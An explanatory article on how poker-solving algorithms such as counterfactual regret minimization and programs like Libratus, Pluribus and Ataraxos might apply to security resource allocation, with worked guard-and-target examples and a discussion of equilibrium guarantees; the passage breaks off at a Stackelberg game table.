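# Poker equilibrium methods in cybersecurity, fraud prevention and the allocation of security resources

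## Hidden-information games and the proposal to use poker methods in security

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. Poker has been one of its models from the start. Émile Borel and John von Neumann, whose papers founded the field in the 1920s, both wanted a mathematical reason for bluffing. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers essentially solved one form of Texas hold'em, the most popular kind of poker, and built programs that beat professionals at two others. Several of these researchers suggested that the same methods might protect computer networks, catch fraud or help plan the defence of physical sites. Their suggestion is based on a similarity between poker and security, and judging how far it extends requires a few exact definitions. A small example with one guard and two targets illustrates most of them.

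### Why a security problem resembles poker

Chess players can both see the whole board, but poker players hold cards that their opponents cannot see, and every bet either reveals a little about those cards or misleads. Von Neumann thought poker was more like real life. *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) opens with his remark that "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception."

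In security, as in poker, each side lacks information about the other. An intruder in a company's network does not know which machines are decoys or which logs the staff read, and the staff do not know whether an intruder is there or what he is after. In Popular Science's *The Computer That Taught Itself To Bluff*, Michael Johanson, one of Bowling's co-authors, compared airport security to a chess game between unequal armies on a hidden board. The airport has guards, dogs and checkpoints, while the terrorist has perhaps a single strong piece.

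In games with hidden information, the value of an action depends on the probability of playing it, according to Brown and Sandholm (2017), the Carnegie Mellon University researchers who built the two-player poker program Libratus. If a poker player bets only with his best hands, opponents soon learn to fold when he bets, and those hands earn him almost nothing. He has to bet with some poor hands too, but if he does so all the time, opponents call and he loses heavily. In chess, by contrast, a strong move stays strong however often a player makes it. Security is like poker in this respect. A patrol that passes a warehouse at ten every night protects it only at that time, and a tax office that never audits small claims can expect many false ones.

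People are poor at mixing their actions randomly. Darren Elias, a professional who lost to the six-player program Pluribus, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) that the program's main strength was its ability to do this perfectly and consistently. "Most people just can't," he added. If guards and fraud investigators have the same weakness, a computer that sets the probabilities and makes the random choices would help them.

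### The terms

In an *imperfect-information game*, at least one player must act without knowing everything that has happened or what the other side holds. Bowling and colleagues note that "game" covers auctions, negotiations and security as well as recreation. Theorists draw such a game as a tree. Each fork is a player's decision or a chance event, such as the deal of a card, and each end point has a *payoff* for each player, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player.

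In Kuhn poker, a simplified version with a three-card deck, a player who holds the queen knows that the opponent has the jack or the king but cannot tell which. The two situations form one *information set*, a group of positions that the acting player cannot tell apart, so he must follow the same plan in both. A network administrator who sees a valid password used at three in the morning faces a similar problem. The user may be an employee abroad or a thief with a stolen password, and the administrator must choose one response for both cases until more evidence comes in.

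A *mixed strategy* is a plan for choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. In a game with many decisions, a full strategy sets these probabilities for every information set the player might reach, including those that rarely come up.

A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one side gains, the other loses. Two-player poker is zero-sum if no casino takes a cut, because the chips only change hands. In a *general-sum* game, one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Much of security looks general-sum. A thief may sell a stolen customer file for a small fraction of what its loss costs the company, and a vandal may not be after anything with a monetary value.

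A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on Pluribus, use this game to show that equilibrium play protects a player from losing on average, though in a game this simple it only breaks even against any opponent. In larger games, opponents make mistakes that the equilibrium player profits from without having to detect them.

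The last term measures how far a strategy falls short. A *best response* is whatever does best against a given opposing strategy. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it, compared with equilibrium play:

exploitability = (opponent's payoff from a best response) − (opponent's payoff at equilibrium)

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses this measure for two-player zero-sum games. The measure is never negative and is zero only for a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium. It describes the worst case, which may never occur against an opponent who plays badly.

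### One guard and two targets

A guard can watch one of two targets. Target A is worth 3 to an attacker and target B is worth 1. The attacker strikes one target, gaining its value if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. Neither side sees the other's choice beforehand. The guard's side loses what the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum. RAND's *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), a primer that did much to popularise game theory, includes a version with two military installations, one three times as valuable as the other.

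If the guard always stands at A, the attacker strikes B and gains 1. If the guard moves to B, the attacker strikes A and gains 3, so the guard should go back to A. With fixed choices, one side always has a reason to switch, so any equilibrium must involve random choices.

Let *p* be the probability that the guard is at A. An attacker who strikes A succeeds when the guard is at B, and gains 3(1 − *p*) on average. An attacker who strikes B succeeds when the guard is at A, and gains *p*. A sensible attacker takes whichever is larger, so the guard wants the larger of the two to be as small as possible. Raising *p* lowers the first figure and raises the second, and the best point is where they meet:

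3(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 3/4.

The guard covers A three times in four, and the expected loss is 0.75 whichever target the attacker chooses.

The attacker faces the same calculation from the other side. Let *q* be the probability that he strikes A. With the guard at A, he gains only when he strikes B, which is worth 1 − *q* on average. With the guard at B, he gains 3*q*. He wants the smaller of these to be as large as possible:

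1 − *q* = 3*q*, which gives *q* = 1/4.

This gives the attacker 0.75 wherever the guard stands. The guard can also limit the loss to 0.75, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes this the Nash equilibrium.

Other plans for the guard fall short of it by different amounts:

| Guard's plan | Attacker's best response | Expected loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | Strike B | 1 | 0.25 |
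| Always at B | Strike A | 3 | 2.25 |
| Half the time at each | Strike A | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| At A with probability 3/4 | Either target | 0.75 | 0 |

A guard who tosses a fair coin to decide where to stand does worse here than one who always stands at A. Randomizing is not useful in itself, and in the wrong proportions it can be worse than being predictable.

In equilibrium, the attacker strikes B three times in four, even though it is worth only a third as much as A. Striking A one time in four is the only frequency at which the guard gains nothing by favouring either post. If the attacker struck A half the time, the guard would do best to stay there permanently, and the attacker's average gain would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Most of the damage in equilibrium comes from B. A successful strike on A does 3 units of damage and happens one time in sixteen (1/4 × 1/4), for an average loss of 3/16. A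 successful strike on B does 1 unit of damage and happens nine times in sixteen (3/4 × 3/4), for an average loss of 9/16. The total average loss is 0.75.

If A were more valuable, say worth 9, the guard would cover it nine times in ten and the attacker would strike it one time in ten. The model therefore predicts, rather surprisingly, that the more valuable target attracts fewer attacks, because the defender guards it so much more closely. Researchers can test this prediction against records of real attacks, but the guard's protection does not depend on it being right. With A's original value, covering it three times in four keeps the expected loss at 0.75 even against an attacker who knows nothing about equilibrium and always strikes the same target. An attacker who can study the guard's habits before choosing a target plays a somewhat different game, which needs separate treatment.

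The example also shows that the right odds at one point in a game depend on what the opponent could get elsewhere in it. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. She can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 if it landed heads and loses her $0.50 if it landed tails. Or she can play on and let the second player guess how it landed, in which case she loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

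If the second player always guesses heads, the first player sells when she has heads and plays on when she has tails, for an average of $0.75. If he always guesses tails, she does the reverse and averages $0.25. His best plan is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing on then earns her exactly as much as selling, and her average falls to zero. If we swap the two selling prices, so that tails sells for more, his best plan is to guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing stage has not changed.

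How often a defender should check one server, or one category of insurance claim, depends on what the attacker could gain from other targets. The defender therefore has to analyze the whole system, or at least a fair summary of it, rather than that server or category alone.

### What the makers of the poker programs proposed

The idea of applying poker methods to security is older than the best-known poker programs. In January 2015, Bowling's group announced that it had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. *Solution to Simplest Poker Game Is Just the Beginning* (Spice, 2015) reported that Tuomas Sandholm, who led the competing work at Carnegie Mellon, named security among the applications, along with business and medicine. Two years later, *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) described a program that beat professionals. The paper said that older poker techniques had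 "shown promise" in defending strategic resources, citing one paper, but said only that its own new technique would "hopefully" open up more possibilities.

Brown and Sandholm were bolder in the Libratus paper of December 2017. They opened with a list of fields in which people act on hidden information, including cybersecurity and military applications. They concluded that "the techniques that we developed are largely domain independent" and therefore apply to other strategic interactions under imperfect information, including non-recreational ones. The university's press statement, *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017), includes the same sentence and mentions that Strategic Machine, a company Sandholm founded, held an exclusive licence to the technology.

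The core algorithms contain very little that is specific to poker. They take any game that someone has written out as a tree with payoffs, and in that sense "domain independent" is a fair description. The qualifier "largely" is still needed, because Brown and Sandholm chose most of the bet sizes that Libratus considered by looking at what earlier poker programs had commonly bet. Their experiments did not test the sentence's implication for security, since they consisted only of scaled-down poker variants, matches against an earlier poker program, and a match against four poker professionals.

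The July 2019 announcement of Pluribus named more fields and made more tentative claims. Facebook AI (2019), whose laboratory had developed the program with Carnegie Mellon, wrote that many real interactions "can potentially be modeled" as situations with hidden information, several parties or both, and with limited communication and collusion among the participants. It gave fraud prevention, cybersecurity and action against harmful content as examples, and wrote that the techniques "may help" researchers develop effective strategies in these fields.

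The strongest reason for doubt comes from the same announcement, in which Facebook AI wrote that two-player zero-sum interactions are common in recreational games but "very rare in real life". These are the only games in which an equilibrium strategy comes with a firm guarantee and CFR, the self-play algorithm behind these programs, provably finds one. Facebook AI used this point to argue for Pluribus, which had won at six-player poker, where the guarantee does not apply. The win shows that the method can succeed without the guarantee in one game, but Facebook AI acknowledged that self-play algorithms fail in some very simple coordination games. It also observed that poker gives players little chance to communicate or collude. Organised fraudsters do both, so fraud prevention may have been a poor example.

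The researchers spoke more freely in interviews. Brown told Kahn (2019), in *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros*, that the work could apply to "countless scenarios", including cybersecurity, where adversaries know little of each other's capabilities and intentions. He added that neither he nor Facebook had immediate plans to commercialise it. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* describes him as "looking to extend this beyond poker", which suggests that this work had still to be done. Sandholm did have commercial plans. A second company of his, Strategy Robot, held licences for defence and intelligence uses, and both he and Brown declared an ownership interest in the two firms in the Pluribus paper. The most confident forecasts therefore came from people who stood to gain if those forecasts proved right, although this does not count against the mathematics.

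The form of the argument has hardly changed since. In 2026, Kubíček and colleagues, again including Sandholm, write that most real-world settings are imperfect-information games, and then test their improved method on standard benchmark games. This is normal in algorithmic research, but the proposal of 2017 and 2019 remains a reasonable conjecture, and the evidence for it has to come from other work.

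### What the evidence has to show

The rules of poker state every legal move, the deck fixes the chances, and the chips measure the outcome exactly. A program can therefore play against itself for as long as the computing budget lasts, with no risk of practising the wrong game. In security, somebody has to supply the moves, chances and payoffs by judgement, and errors can do serious damage. Suppose the guard in the example values A at 3 when its true value is 9. Covering A three times in four now exposes the guard's side to an expected loss of 2.25, where the right odds would have held it to 0.9, even though the algorithm solved the stated game perfectly. The usefulness of these methods therefore depends a good deal on how accurately defenders can write down moves, knowledge and payoffs, and on how badly the solution degrades when they get these wrong.

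Networks and patrol areas differ from card games in size and shape, they change during the contest, and the two sides rarely want exactly opposite things. Experiments on model games and simulated networks can test whether CFR and related algorithms still compute good strategies under those conditions.

An equilibrium strategy limits a defender's losses against an attacker who finds and exploits every weakness, but real attackers may repeat old habits or choose targets by convenience. A defence fitted to their past behaviour might then lose less than the equilibrium strategy, at least until they change. A fair test therefore compares the equilibrium strategy with alternatives a defender would actually consider, such as a fixed rule, a uniformly random rota or a statistical model of past attacks, and uses opponents who resemble real attackers. It is hardest to establish whether organisations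 that adopted such methods suffered fewer or less costly attacks than they would have otherwise.

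## How poker programs compute a strategy

In the two-target example, a few lines of algebra were enough to find the guard's equilibrium strategy of covering A three times in four. Poker is far too large to solve that way. Even two-player limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, and a full strategy needs probabilities for each of them. Poker programs instead play both sides of the game millions or billions of times, and after each round they shift probability towards the actions that would have done better.

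### Regret matching

The rule for shifting the probabilities is called *regret matching*, and the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced it in 2000. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains it with a game of rock-paper-scissors for a dollar. A player who chose rock and lost to paper would have drawn with paper and won a dollar with scissors. His *regret* for an action is what it would have earned minus what he got, so his regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. He keeps a running total for each action and chooses his next action with probabilities proportional to the positive totals, here 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. If no total is positive, he chooses each action with equal probability.

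Suppose the guard and the attacker both follow this rule and start by choosing each target with probability 1/2. We use average payoffs instead of single random choices to keep the arithmetic exact. In round one, the attacker would earn 1.5 by striking A and 0.5 by striking B, while his even mixture earns 1, so his regrets are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The guard would lose 0.5 by standing at A and 1.5 by standing at B, while the even mixture loses 1, so the guard's regrets are also +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

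In round two, both choose A with certainty, and the attack fails. The attacker would have gained 1 at B, so his total for B rises to +0.5. This equals his total for A, so in round three he splits evenly between the two. The guard would have been 3 worse off at B, so the guard's total for B drops to −3.5 and the guard stays at A.

| Round | Guard at A | Attacker strikes A | Guard's average so far | Attacker's average so far |
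|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Equilibrium | 0.75 | 0.25 | | |

The current strategies never settle. In round ten the guard always stands at B, and an attacker who met that strategy would strike A and gain 3. In round 100 the guard always stands at A and the attacker always strikes B. The averages change too, but less and less, because each new round is a smaller share of the total. After 100 rounds the guard's average strategy has an exploitability of only 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the guard's current strategy. Neller and Lanctot likewise say that, in general, the strategies computed in single rounds are "highly erratic" and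 only the average converges.

A defender should therefore run the rule in simulation and use the average strategy in practice. Neller and Lanctot warn that a live opponent who understands regret matching could work out the next mixture and exploit it before the regrets adjust. From round four to round eight, for example, the attacker hits B every time while the guard is still at A. Over a long enough contest, the guard's average loss would fall to the equilibrium level or below, whatever the attacker did, but an organisation may not be able to withstand the early losses.

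### From one decision to a whole game

Poker has a long sequence of decisions, and the value of each depends on the others. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), introduced in 2007, handles this by running regret matching separately at every information set. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* how to measure regret at one information set so that reducing it also reduces regret across the whole game.

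Let σ stand for the current strategies of both players, *h* for a position in the information set *I*, *z* for an end point of the game and *u*ᵢ(*z*) for player *i*'s payoff there. The *counterfactual value* of the information set to player *i* is

*v*ᵢ(σ, *I*) = Σ π₋ᵢ(*h*) × π(*h*, *z*) × *u*ᵢ(*z*)

where the sum runs over every *h* in *I* and every *z* that can follow it. The term π(*h*, *z*) is the probability of getting from *h* to *z*. The term π₋ᵢ(*h*) is the probability that chance and the opponent bring the game to *h*, leaving out player *i*'s own choices. The *counterfactual regret* for an action *a* in round *t* compares always taking *a* at that point with what the player currently does there:

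*r*ᵗ(*I*, *a*) = *v*ᵢ(σᵗ with *a* at *I*, *I*) − *v*ᵢ(σᵗ, *I*)

CFR adds these regrets up over the rounds and applies regret matching to the totals.

In the case of the administrator who sees a valid password used at three in the morning, an employee abroad might log in at that hour on 2% of nights and a thief with a stolen password on 0.5%. Locking out an employee scores −1, admitting a thief scores −20, and the other outcomes score 0. Always blocking has a counterfactual value of −0.02 × 1 = −0.02, and always admitting has a value of −0.005 × 20 = −0.10. An administrator who currently does each half the time gets −0.06, so the regret is +0.04 for blocking and −0.04 for admitting. In the next round she blocks every such login. The thief's regrets then change, he starts to prefer office hours, and the 0.5% falls.

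Now suppose the administrator must first decide whether to allow remote access at all, and at present she almost always forbids it, so she hardly ever sees a login at night. CFR calculates her regrets about handling these logins as if she had allowed access, which is why they are called counterfactual. If it weighted those regrets by how rarely she allows access, it would learn very little about how to handle the logins, and so could never find that remote access is worth allowing once she handles them well.

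The average strategy also needs some care in a sequential game. Zinkevich and colleagues weight each round by πᵢᵗ(*I*), the probability that the player's own choices in that round would lead to the information set:

average σ(*I*, *a*) = Σₜ πᵢᵗ(*I*) σᵗ(*I*, *a*) / Σₜ πᵢᵗ(*I*)

They proved that a player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. They also proved that if neither player's average regret exceeds some number ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from the average strategies. Together these results limit the exploitability after *T* rounds:

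exploitability ≤ 2Δ × |*I*| × √|*A*| / √*T*

Here Δ is the difference between the best and worst payoffs, |*I*| is the number of information sets of whichever player has more, and |*A*| is the largest number of actions at any of those sets. Halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. For the guard and the attacker, the limit is about 8.5/√*T*, so guaranteeing 0.01 takes about 720,000 rounds. In practice, CFR usually does much better than the limit. After 100 rounds, the limit for the guard is 0.85, but the actual figure is 0.05.

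Outside two-player zero-sum games the theory is much less complete, as Gibson (2013) noted, although CFR had produced winning programs for three-player hold'em.

A later version called CFR+ converges faster, and Bowling's group used it to solve limit hold'em. Bošanský's (2018) *Algorithms for Solving Dynamic Games with Imperfect Information*, a tutorial with security examples, lists three changes: CFR+ resets any negative regret total to zero, updates the players in turn instead of together, and gives later rounds more weight in the average. In the two-target example, the reset makes the guard react sooner. Without it, the guard's total for B is −4.5 after round three, and it takes five straight attacks on B to bring the total above zero, so the guard does not react until round nine. With the reset alone, the guard reacts in round five.

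### Abstraction and the blueprint

CFR has to store a regret total for every action at every information set, and games quickly become too large for computers to handle. Bošanský's tutorial includes a small game in which an attacker and a defender compete for the machines in a network. Its tree has 15,685 positions if the game lasts three turns, 495,205 if it lasts four and 16.7 million if it lasts five.

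Poker researchers dealt with this through *abstraction*, solving a smaller game that treats similar situations as identical. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the starting hands of limit hold'em into ten equal groups by strength, with a bonus for hands whose prospects were still very uncertain. They then split each group into ten after every new deal. This cut the number of information sets from 3 × 10¹⁴ to 57 million. Two billion rounds of CFR, each on a random deal, took less than 14 days on four processors. The resulting strategy was exploitable by 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with a loss of 750 thousandths for a player who always folds.

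That figure applies only inside the abstract game. An opponent who can distinguish hands that the abstraction treats as identical may win more, and Zinkevich and colleagues could not calculate how much more because the full game was too large. A network defender who puts every office computer in one category has the same weakness if intruders can tell the payroll clerk's machine from the receptionist's.

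Programs for no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount they hold, must group bets as well as cards. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the Pluribus paper, gives the example of bets of $200 and $201, which call for nearly the same response. The solution to the abstract game is called the *blueprint strategy*. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the blueprint of Libratus was detailed for the early betting rounds but only approximate for the later ones, which contain many more situations.

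### Search during play

The program refines the blueprint during the match. As a hand progresses, most of the game tree can no longer be reached, and the program can solve what is left in much finer detail. Libratus did this for the later part of each hand. As the Coin Toss example showed, that part could not be solved as a separate game, so Libratus had to find a solution that fitted the blueprint for the whole game.

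Searching to the end of the game takes a lot of computation, and chess programs avoid it by looking a few moves ahead and estimating the value of each position they reach. This goes wrong when information is hidden. Suppose a program chooses the guard's post by looking only at the guard's own move, and assumes the attacker will then play his equilibrium strategy, striking A one time in four. The guard then loses 0.75 on average at either post. Because the estimated values are equal, the program may put the guard at B every time, and an attacker who notices will strike A and gain 3.

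The error comes from holding the attacker's strategy fixed beyond the point where the search stops. If the attacker can choose to strike either A or B after that point, the program finds that each fixed post loses to one of those choices, and it returns to the three-in-four mixture. Brown and Sandholm built a version of this into Pluribus, which they describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Where its search stops, each remaining player can continue with the blueprint or with one of three variants that fold, call or raise more often. These four options only roughly approximate everything an opponent might do, but they were enough to discourage unbalanced play.

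DeepStack instead trained a neural network to estimate values at the point where the search stops. Bošanský explains that such an estimate has to cover all the hands the players might hold, because a single position has no value of its own. DeepStack beat professionals over 44,000 hands, according to Amii, the Alberta institute for machine intelligence.

### The Libratus and Pluribus matches

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals over three weeks. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), and The Gradient's *Libratus* reports a statistical significance of 99.98%. The length of the match mattered because luck dominates short matches. Zinkevich and colleagues estimated that in limit hold'em, a player who is better by a hundredth of a small bet per hand needs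 over a million hands to show it with 95% certainty.

In 2019, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time from a pool of 13. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, as Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reported. In another format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands on average. Ferguson lost 2.5 per 100. These are small samples for poker, so Brown and Sandholm used a statistical technique that removes part of the luck from the results.

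Pluribus needed far less computing than Libratus. Libratus used about 15 million core hours (one processor core running for an hour) over two months to develop its strategies, and 50 nodes of a supercomputer to play, according to *Life Isn’t Chess*, from PSC, the Pittsburgh centre that operated the machine. Pluribus trained for eight days on 12,400 core hours, about 1,200 times less, and played on a single node. Looking only a few moves ahead probably accounts for much of the reduction during play. By 2019, the computing needed to find a strategy was no longer a serious obstacle for a security team, provided that the problem was enough like poker.

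### Ataraxos and much larger amounts of hidden information

In many security problems, more is hidden than in poker. The search methods behind DeepStack and Libratus keep track of every hand a player might hold, and Texas hold'em has only 1,326 of these. Bošanský pointed out in 2018 that this would be hard to do in network defence. Poker players see every bet, but a defender usually does not see which machine an intruder has just infected. The number of possible situations therefore grows exponentially with the number of turns, and a patient intruder may take many turns.

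The board game Stratego presents a similar difficulty. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind (2022) built its program DeepNash without search, and it reached the top three on the largest online Stratego platform. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which uses search and beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026, according to Zewe's report for MIT, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

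Ataraxos uses *reinforcement learning* instead of CFR. A neural network plays against itself and raises the probability of moves that lead to wins. In hidden-information games, strategies learned this way tend to cycle, as the guard's and the attacker's did. CFR deals with the cycling by averaging over all the rounds, whereas Ataraxos reduces it with a penalty that pulls the network's choices back towards random play. Sokota and colleagues begin training with a strong penalty and rapid changes to the network, then reduce both together. The strategy then settles enough for the program to use it directly.

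A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from records of self-play games, where the identities of those pieces are known. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from this network. It plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 moves, using its own strategy for both sides, and then shifts some probability towards the moves that turned out best. This takes a little over a second.

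Search raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength also used in chess, from 2095 to 2218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term that keeps the search close to the trained strategy, the rating fell to 1733, far below its level without search. They attribute the drop to overfitting, in which the search adapted to the network's own style of play and did badly against opponents who played differently. The guard had much the same problem, since he seemed equally safe at either post only as long as the attacker kept to his expected strategy. A defender who plans in detail against a simulated attacker likewise risks doing badly against a real one who behaves differently.

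Niemeijer played 20 games over three weeks, and Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. He knew that its strategy would not adapt to him and had time between games to look for weaknesses, so the match tests the strategy's resistance to exploitation better than a single game. Twenty games still give a human little chance of finding a subtle flaw, and the result puts no upper limit on how much an opponent trained specifically against Ataraxos could gain. The program also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

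Training Ataraxos took one week on 16 high-end graphics processors and cost a few thousand dollars. It used 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash needed. Sokota and colleagues used the same design to beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. *Dou dizhu* resembles organised fraud more closely than two-player poker does, though partners can communicate only through the cards they play.

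Researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly outperform general-purpose reinforcement learning when information is hidden. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes work co-authored by Sokota that cast doubt on this assumption. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides more evidence. Lisý and Schmid had worked on DeepStack, but for Generals.io, an online war game in which each player sees only part of the map, they used plain self-play with no search. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The program still benefited from averaging, since a running average of the network's recent versions consistently played better than the latest one.

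Gabriele Farina, senior author on the Ataraxos paper, told Zewe that techniques developed for games like poker "definitely could not scale" to Stratego. Zewe names cybersecurity as a possible use of the new system. If they are right, the best candidates for large security problems may now be the poker algorithms' successors, which have impressive match records but lack CFR's guarantee.

### What all these methods need

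Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical systems are within reach for problems that have "fast, accurate simulators". Such a simulator must reproduce the rules and payoffs correctly and play quickly. CFR needs one, and so does PSRO, the method used in several network defence experiments.

The Stratego simulator had to include rules as detailed as how long one piece may chase another. Networks have no rulebook, and an intruder may use a technique that nobody put in the model. The basic form of CFR also needs a game tree of finite length, but Bošanský asks why a fight over machines in a network should stop after a fixed number of turns. When Sokota and colleagues trained a version of Ataraxos on randomly arranged pieces, it made bad assumptions about its opponents' pieces and played much worse. A defender who starts from a wrong guess about where intruders get in could have similar trouble.

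The best strategy also depends on the payoffs, as the example of the guard who undervalued target A showed. The administrator's decision to block the login depended on assigning a loss of 20 to admitting a thief. If the true loss is below 4, she should let the login through.

The simulator also has to be fast. The Stratego simulator makes millions of moves per second, and the one Straka and colleagues built for their war game reaches 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor. If a realistic copy of a company's network took one minute to play through an attack, playing 163 million games, as many as Ataraxos needed, would take about 310 years on one copy and nearly four months on a thousand.

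## What an equilibrium guarantees when the opponent is an attacker

CFR finds equilibrium strategies, so its usefulness to a defender depends on what an equilibrium protects against. In a two-player zero-sum game, von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that an equilibrium strategy limits the defender's expected loss to the lowest level any strategy can guarantee, whatever the attacker does. Outside poker, attackers violate the theorem's conditions in several ways. Some violations weaken the protection only slightly, while others remove it.

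### The minimax theorem

A cautious player might assume that whatever mixed strategy she chooses, her opponent will find the reply that hurts her most. Her best plan is then the one whose worst outcome is least bad, her *maximin* strategy. Her opponent can do the same from the other side and look for the strategy that most limits her payoff. Von Neumann proved that both calculations arrive at the same number. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, writes the theorem in this form:

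max over σ₁ of [min over *s*₂ of *u*₁(σ₁, *s*₂)] = min over σ₂ of [max over *s*₁ of *u*₁(*s*₁, σ₂)]

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the players' mixed strategies, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are single actions, and *u*₁ is the first player's payoff. The common number is the *value* of the game. In the example with one guard and two targets, worth 3 and 1, the value is an average loss of 0.75 for the guard's side.

This limit holds whatever the attacker does, but only on average. A guard who covers A three times in four can still lose 3 on the first night. A company that could not survive one such loss has to account for that in the payoffs.

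The full theorem holds only for two players with exactly opposed interests. A defender who applies it also needs the right payoffs, a complete list of actions and a correct idea of what the attacker sees before acting.

### Attackers who want something else

The guard's limit of 0.75 still holds if the attacker has other motives, because it was calculated from the guard's own losses of 3 and 1. But the guard can no longer be sure that no other plan would do better. Suppose a thief would get 1 from either target, while the guard's side still loses 3 at A and 1 at B. If the guard covers A 51% of the time and the thief knows it, he prefers B, and the average loss is 0.51. If the guard has misjudged him and he wants A more, he strikes A and the average loss is 3 × 0.49 = 1.47. Compared with the cautious plan, acting on the guess about his motives lowers the average loss by 0.24 if the guess is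 right and raises it by 0.72 if it is wrong.

A Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game may not even protect the defender as well as the cautious plan does. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) studied games in which an attacker strikes one target, and covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They proved that the defender's Nash strategies in these games are exactly those that minimise what a best-responding attacker can gain, so they do not depend on the size of the defender's own losses.

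In one of their examples, three targets attract the attacker equally, but the defender earns 1, 2 or 3 for catching him at the first, second or third. The Nash strategy covers each target a third of the time, so the defender earns 1/3 on average if the attacker chooses the first target. The maximin strategy covers the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 and earns 6/11 on average whichever target he chooses. A planner who buys an equilibrium strategy for a general-sum problem should therefore ask whether it limits the attacker's gain or the organisation's loss.

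The same theorem makes zero-sum games much easier to solve. Conitzer notes that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves them efficiently, whereas nobody knows a fast algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player general-sum game. *Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) presents fast algorithms for security games that learn through self-play by minimising regret, as CFR does. They find an approximate Nash equilibrium if the game is zero-sum. Otherwise, they find only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which the two sides' choices may depend on each other as if a coordinator had arranged them, although a defender and a burglar have no coordinator.

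Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's equilibrium strategies stay the same if her payoffs are replaced with the exact opposite of the attacker's. She can therefore solve the resulting zero-sum game and use her half of the solution in the original game. At least for a single attack on a single target, a poker-style algorithm can still find the defender's Nash strategy, provided that somebody knows the attacker's payoffs. This makes Facebook AI's remark that two-player zero-sum interactions are very rare in real life less damaging than it looks.

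The defender also need not worry about which equilibrium strategy the attacker plays. In many general-sum games, if two players each follow a different equilibrium, their strategies together may not form an equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that this cannot happen in their security games. The defender's payoff can still depend on which equilibrium strategy the attacker chooses. In another of their examples, the defender gets 1 if the attacker always strikes the first target and 2/3 if he sometimes strikes the second, though the attacker earns the same either way.

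### Attackers who watch first

A burglar may watch a warehouse for weeks before he breaks in. Theorists model this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the leader, here the defender, commits to a mixed strategy, and the follower observes the probabilities and responds. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm examined how to compute the best strategy to commit to, and much of the work on security games builds on theirs.

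A leader can benefit from being watched. In the following game, the leader chooses the row and the follower chooses the column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

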